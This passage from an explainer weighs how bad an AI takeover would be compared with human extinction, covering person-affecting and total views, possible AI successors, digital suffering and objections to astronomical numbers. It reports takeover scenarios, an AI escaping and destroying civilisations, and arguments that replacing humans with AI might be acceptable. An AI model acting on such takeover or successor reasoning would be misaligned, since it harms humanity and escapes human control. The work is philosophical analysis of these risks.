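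Human extinction might not prevent a bad future, because an alien civilisation or an AI could settle space instead. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that even someone who expects humanity's future to be bad should expect worse from either of these, since they would be less likely to share human values. Humans could also change their minds and decide not to expand, while an AI indifferent to suffering would have no reason to reconsider. Brauner and Grosse-Holz put only a small value on this chance to reconsider, because people wise enough to stop for moral reasons would probably have expanded fairly humanely.

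### Whose losses count

These points depend on the view that it is bad for possible people never to exist. On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, including the well-being of people who would not otherwise exist. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist anyway. The 10³⁸ people who are never born are not victims on this view, because they never exist to be harmed.

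A person-affecting view can reverse the ranking. Extinction would kill 8 billion people, and the worst nuclear war in the famine study could kill more than 5 billion. Greenblatt expects an AI takeover to kill about half of humanity on average, or 4 billion, though it would also leave the survivors powerless. If only deaths among people now alive mattered, the average takeover would be less bad than that war, whether or not the AI spread beyond Earth.

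A person-affecting view also counts any aliens harmed by the AI as victims. Nothing that happens on Earth can affect who is born on a distant planet until something from Earth arrives, so anyone living there when the machines came would have existed anyway. A single planet with as many people as Earth could double the number of deaths. On this view, whether other civilisations exist matters much more than how many stars the AI takes over.

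Many people hold a view in between, seeing no duty to create happy people but thinking it would be wrong to create someone whose life was nothing but misery. On this asymmetric view, a universe full of suffering would be terrible but an empty one would not be a tragedy, so extinction with no successor would be far better than an AI expansion that created miserable minds. It would be about the same as an expansion that created no minds and met no aliens.

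#### Dying out and being gone

Philosophers who write about human extinction distinguish the process of dying out from the state of being extinct. They disagree mainly about whether being extinct is bad in addition to whatever is bad about dying out.

Equivalence views hold that extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths it involves. On these views, an AI that killed everyone would have caused the largest massacre possible, but nothing bad would have happened if humanity disappeared because everyone freely chose not to have children. An AI that used honest arguments to persuade people to make that choice would have done no wrong by causing extinction, though it might still do wrong when it reached other planets.

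On further-loss views, humanity's absence is an additional loss. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. Supporters of the total view see the loss as all the happiness that will never exist. Other people would mourn unfinished science, music that nobody will hear again, or the loss of what may be the only beings in the universe that can act for moral reasons.

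An AI successor could preserve some of what humans value and not the rest. It might complete physics and store every symphony without anyone enjoying the music. Some writers also define "humanity" to include machine descendants whose moral status is at least equal to ours. Under that definition, if such an AI replaced *Homo sapiens*, it would not count as human extinction, even if 8 billion people had died.

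Pro-extinctionists believe that the world would be better without humans, although nearly all of them oppose killing anyone to bring that about. Those who want humans gone for nature's sake have good reason to fear an AI takeover, since the machines could boil the oceans. Those who think life contains too much suffering might welcome an empty universe but fear one in which an AI kept creating minds. The nineteenth-century philosopher Eduard von Hartmann hoped that civilisation would eventually find a way to end all life everywhere, so he is one of the few people who might have seen some value in an AI that sterilised every planet it reached and then created no minds of its own.

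#### What people outside philosophy think

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of Parfit's question to members of the British and American public and to British students. They asked them to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst. But only about a quarter thought, as Parfit would have, that the difference between 80% dying and everyone dying was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying.

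The answers depended on how the researchers posed the question. More participants considered extinction uniquely bad when the question was about zebras instead of humans, when the disaster sterilised people instead of killing them, or when the researchers reminded participants to think about the long term. When participants were told that humanity would otherwise have an extremely good future, about three-quarters agreed with Parfit.

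So most people seem to focus on the immediate victims unless something draws their attention to the future. This evidence about how people think doesn't settle who is right. The study also left out machines that spread through space, so it provides no direct evidence on whether people would consider them worse than extinction.

### Whether an AI could be a worthy successor

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if AI systems took over and killed everyone, since humans also replaced earlier species. Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans against digital life. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss both remarks in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another supplement to their book.

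*Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* examines a more careful version of this idea from a 2018 post by Christiano. In his thought experiment, people simulate evolution on an Earth-like planet until a civilisation appears, then show its members the real world and hand over control to them. Nobody has trained these beings to do what humans want, so they are not aligned in Christiano's sense. But they might love their children, make art and care about justice, and a universe they controlled might be a good one.

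Christiano also gave a moral argument for handing over control, based on the golden rule. Another civilisation might someday have the chance to hand control to beings like us, and we would want it to. The humans in his example could therefore run tests first, and give control only to a civilisation that would have been equally generous in their place. He thought deciding which AIs would make good successors might be the most important open question in moral philosophy, because people can't put it off until after they have built such an AI.

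He did not think that every AI would be an acceptable successor. He suggested that people who are happy to let AI descendants choose their own path may be picturing children, when a corporation is an equally good comparison. A company's automated successor might spread through the galaxy still pursuing some strange version of profit. An AI that had seized power and killed its makers would also have clearly failed the golden-rule test.

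*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* is more optimistic, arguing that people who see no value in a future run by misaligned AI are often imagining a paperclip maximiser. It cites a Twitter poll as evidence of this influence. A real AI might have a varied mix of goals, partly learned from human writing. A future run by humans may also be less valuable than it sounds, because few people devote their lives to creating as much happiness as possible. A human civilisation might leave most of its galaxies unused or use them for something other than good lives.

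Yudkowsky and Soares say they care about minds of every kind, including digital ones, and want humanity to build a superintelligence someday. They object to the kind they expect humanity to build if it hurries. They argue that it might not be conscious, and that even if it were, it would be unlikely to want a universe full of other flourishing minds. An AI that wanted all the resources would also prevent any other civilisation from developing within its reach, including strange and wonderful ones that a tolerant person would like to see. They therefore see respect for other kinds of minds as a reason not to give absolute power to one that lacks that respect.

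A story by Soares illustrates why complicated goals don't guarantee anything worth having. Two engineers reassure each other that their AI will have complicated goals. It escapes, burns humanity and several young alien civilisations for fuel, and fills galaxies with elaborate puppet shows. No two shows are alike, but the puppets feel nothing and nobody is watching.

The story is a response to the claim that a complex AI must be valuable, but it does not show that puppet shows are more likely than something better. For that, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on their wider argument that training produces goals far from anything people would choose. Someone who rejected that argument could accept everything else they say about tolerance and still expect a decent successor.

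If a single AI ran a whole galaxy, the amount of well-being there would also depend less on whether the AI was conscious than on how many other minds it created and how it treated them. Even a conscious AI of that size might be only one very large mind. Christiano similarly considers an AI's preferences much more important than its experiences, because its preferences determine what happens to everything else.

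An aligned superintelligence could also create digital minds, so accepting that such minds matter doesn't justify letting a misaligned AI take over. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather wait until people understand what they are building. By Ord's figures, waiting a thousand years would put only about one five-millionth of the reachable universe out of reach.

### Whether an AI could create vast suffering

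An AI that was indifferent to suffering could create a great deal of it without intending to. It might build minds to run factories, fly probes or solve problems, and some of those minds might be able to suffer. Many kinds of animals evolved to feel pain, presumably because it helps them avoid harm. If pain turned out to be an efficient way to make digital workers avoid harm too, an indifferent AI would have no reason to look for a design that caused less suffering.

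Brauner and Grosse-Holz agree that the welfare of such tools could matter more than that of the powerful beings who use them, because there might be so many more tools. But they see no strong reason to assume that the tools would suffer. For wild animals, one fatal mistake is worse than one missed meal, which may have made pain stronger than pleasure. A designed mind would not need to have that imbalance. A little concern from the designers could also do a lot of good, but a completely indifferent AI would have none.

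In *Welfare Biology and AI*, Drescher suggests that digital workers might be miserable if given impossible tasks, endless monotonous work, or conflicting instructions that lead to punishment whatever they do. Current AI agents receive negative rewards in training, but whether they experience anything is an open question. She compares them to nematodes, tiny worms that might feel something unpleasant without any sense of self.

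#### Replaying evolution

Drescher also describes how an AI could produce suffering on a much larger scale by simulating the history of animal life. An AI might simulate evolution many times to see what values intelligent species tend to have, which could help it learn what other superintelligences are like before it meets or bargains with them. Her calculation covers the last 500 million years, or 1.6 × 10¹⁶ seconds.

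| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Activity of all animal neurons | 10²⁵ neurons alive at a time × 1.6 × 10¹⁶ seconds | 1.6 × 10⁴¹ neuron-seconds |
| Computing needed | 10⁷ operations for each neuron-second | 1.6 × 10⁴⁸ operations |
| Time for one run | 10⁴² operations a second, using all the Sun's power | About 3 weeks |
| Time for a million runs | One after another | About 50,000 years |
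| Animal life in a million runs | 10²² animals at a time × 1.6 × 10¹⁶ seconds × 10⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁴⁴ animal-seconds |

The animals now on Earth live through about 3 × 10²⁹ animal-seconds a year. A million runs, powered by one star, would therefore contain as much animal life as 500 trillion years on Earth.

The arithmetic is sound, but several of the assumptions behind it are doubtful. One is that the AI would have to simulate every worm in detail. An AI that wanted to learn only about the values of intelligent species could model a few thousand individuals carefully and fill in the background with statistics. Drescher accepts this, and says that such simulations might contain no more suffering than Earth's wildlife does now. Her high figure applies to an AI that wants to study evolution itself.

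The AI may also need far fewer than a million runs. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so going from 10,000 runs to a million takes 100 times the computing but makes the result only 10 times as precise.

A simulated worm might not be able to feel anything. If feeling depends on chemistry inside each cell, a simulation that models only whole neurons would not produce it. Drescher estimates that a molecular simulation would take 30 million years per run with the power of one star, so an AI could hardly run a million of them without a great many stars.

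One way to weigh these doubts is to compare the simulations with real nature. A million runs would contain 500,000 times as much animal life as another billion years of wildlife on Earth. If someone thinks there is more than a one-in-500,000 chance that the AI would run them in full detail and that the simulated animals would feel as much as real ones, they should expect more suffering from the simulations than from the rest of Earth's natural history. Doubts about whether worms suffer at all don't affect this comparison, since they apply equally to real worms.

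But animal-seconds don't measure suffering, since most of them come from nematodes and insects, and some of that time might be neutral or pleasant. By Bostrom's estimate of the computing a human brain needs, the same computing could run 5 × 10²⁷ human minds for a century each. An AI that used it to run unhappy workers with minds like ours could cause more suffering than Drescher describes, even without simulating any worms. If unconscious software did the work better, the AI could cause no suffering.

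Deliberate cruelty would be worse still, because an AI that wanted suffering could design minds to suffer as much as possible. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider this unlikely, since there are vastly more ways for an agent's values to be unrelated to ours than to be exactly opposed. A threat or conflict between AIs might still give one of them a strategic reason to cause suffering. If a small chance of such an outcome counts heavily, it could outweigh everything else in the comparison of the four outcomes.

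### Objections to astronomical numbers

#### Risk adds up over time

Thorstad argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that people who believe humanity is in great danger should expect its future to be short. Suppose each century that humanity survives has value *v*, and the chance of extinction in each century is *r*. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

In this model, if the risk is 20% a century, the whole future is worth only as much as four centuries. Removing all of this century's risk would raise that value to *v*/*r*, where *v* is the value of one century and *r* is the risk per century. The gain is exactly *v*, or one century's value, whatever the level of risk.

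The usual reply is that the present is unusually dangerous and that the risk will fall if humanity survives it. If the risk fell to one in a million per century, surviving this century would be worth a million centuries, and removing a 20% risk now would be worth 200,000 centuries. Similarly, Ćirković included accumulated risk in his formula for the total number of conscious moments, and he expected that risk to be concentrated before a civilisation spreads into space.

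Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. To have even a 50% chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need to keep the average risk below about one in 14 million per century. An aligned superintelligence might be able to do this, but that depends on technology and politics, and nobody can predict it with much confidence.

If humanity would probably die out soon anyway, extinction would be a much smaller loss than Bostrom's numbers imply. The harm that an expanding AI does to other civilisations, or to minds it creates, doesn't shrink in the same way, because it depends on how long the AI lasts. A system spread across thousands of stars with unchanging goals could outlast any civilisation that humans would have built. So the shorter someone expects the human future to be, the larger the share of the total loss that comes from the AI's expansion.

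#### The far future is hard to predict

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), Tarsney asks whether people can affect the distant future in any predictable way. Even if they prevent a disaster, some later event may cancel the benefit. A different disaster might destroy humanity a thousand years later, or humanity might have survived the first one without help. If such events happen at a rate *r* each year, the expected benefit is

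∫ *v*(*t*) e^(−*rt*) d*t*

where *v*(*t*) is the value at stake in year *t*. For a civilisation that stays the same size, the integral is proportional to 1/*r*. For one that expands through space, *v*(*t*) grows roughly with the cube of time, and the integral is proportional to 1/*r*⁴. A tenfold increase in *r* would then divide the answer by 10,000.

Expansion therefore makes the stakes much higher and much more sensitive to a number that is hard to estimate. Tarsney finds that the case for focusing on the far future looks strong if the aim is simply to maximise expected value. But on some reasonable assumptions, that case depends on very small probabilities that a civilisation will be extraordinarily large and stable.

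A misaligned AI could be one of the more predictable influences on the far future. Human institutions drift, but a superintelligence would have a reason to protect its goals and might be able to do so for billions of years. If it would succeed, preventing its takeover would make a lasting difference. The size of that difference would depend on what the AI would have done with the galaxies it controlled, which we still couldn't predict.

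#### Betting on tiny probabilities

Very large numbers can make almost any action look worthwhile. Bostrom estimates that our supercluster could support 10³⁸ human lives per century. An action with a one in 10²⁰ chance of securing one such century would save 10¹⁸ lives on average, more than 100 million times the number of people now alive. By this reasoning, someone should let everyone on Earth die for that one in 10²⁰ chance. Most people conclude that the reasoning is flawed.

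One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but any threshold looks arbitrary, and many risks that are each small enough to ignore could together be a serious danger. Another remedy is to cap the value an outcome can have. A second supercluster full of happy people might then add almost nothing to the first, which many supporters of the total view find hard to accept.

The objection is weaker against concern about AI than against concern about particle accelerators destroying the galaxy. Hubinger's estimate of over 10% for human extinction within a decade is far from tiny. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI takeover, a 50% chance that the AI would then expand beyond Earth, and a 5% chance that the expansion would create vast suffering. The combined chance is one in 400, and people buy insurance against less likely events.

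The chance that any one person's work will prevent the takeover is much smaller, so the concern about tiny probabilities applies again. One vote also almost never decides an election, but people still have reason to care who wins. Decisions by a government or an AI company, however, could change the risk by whole percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average, not counting any lives in other galaxies.
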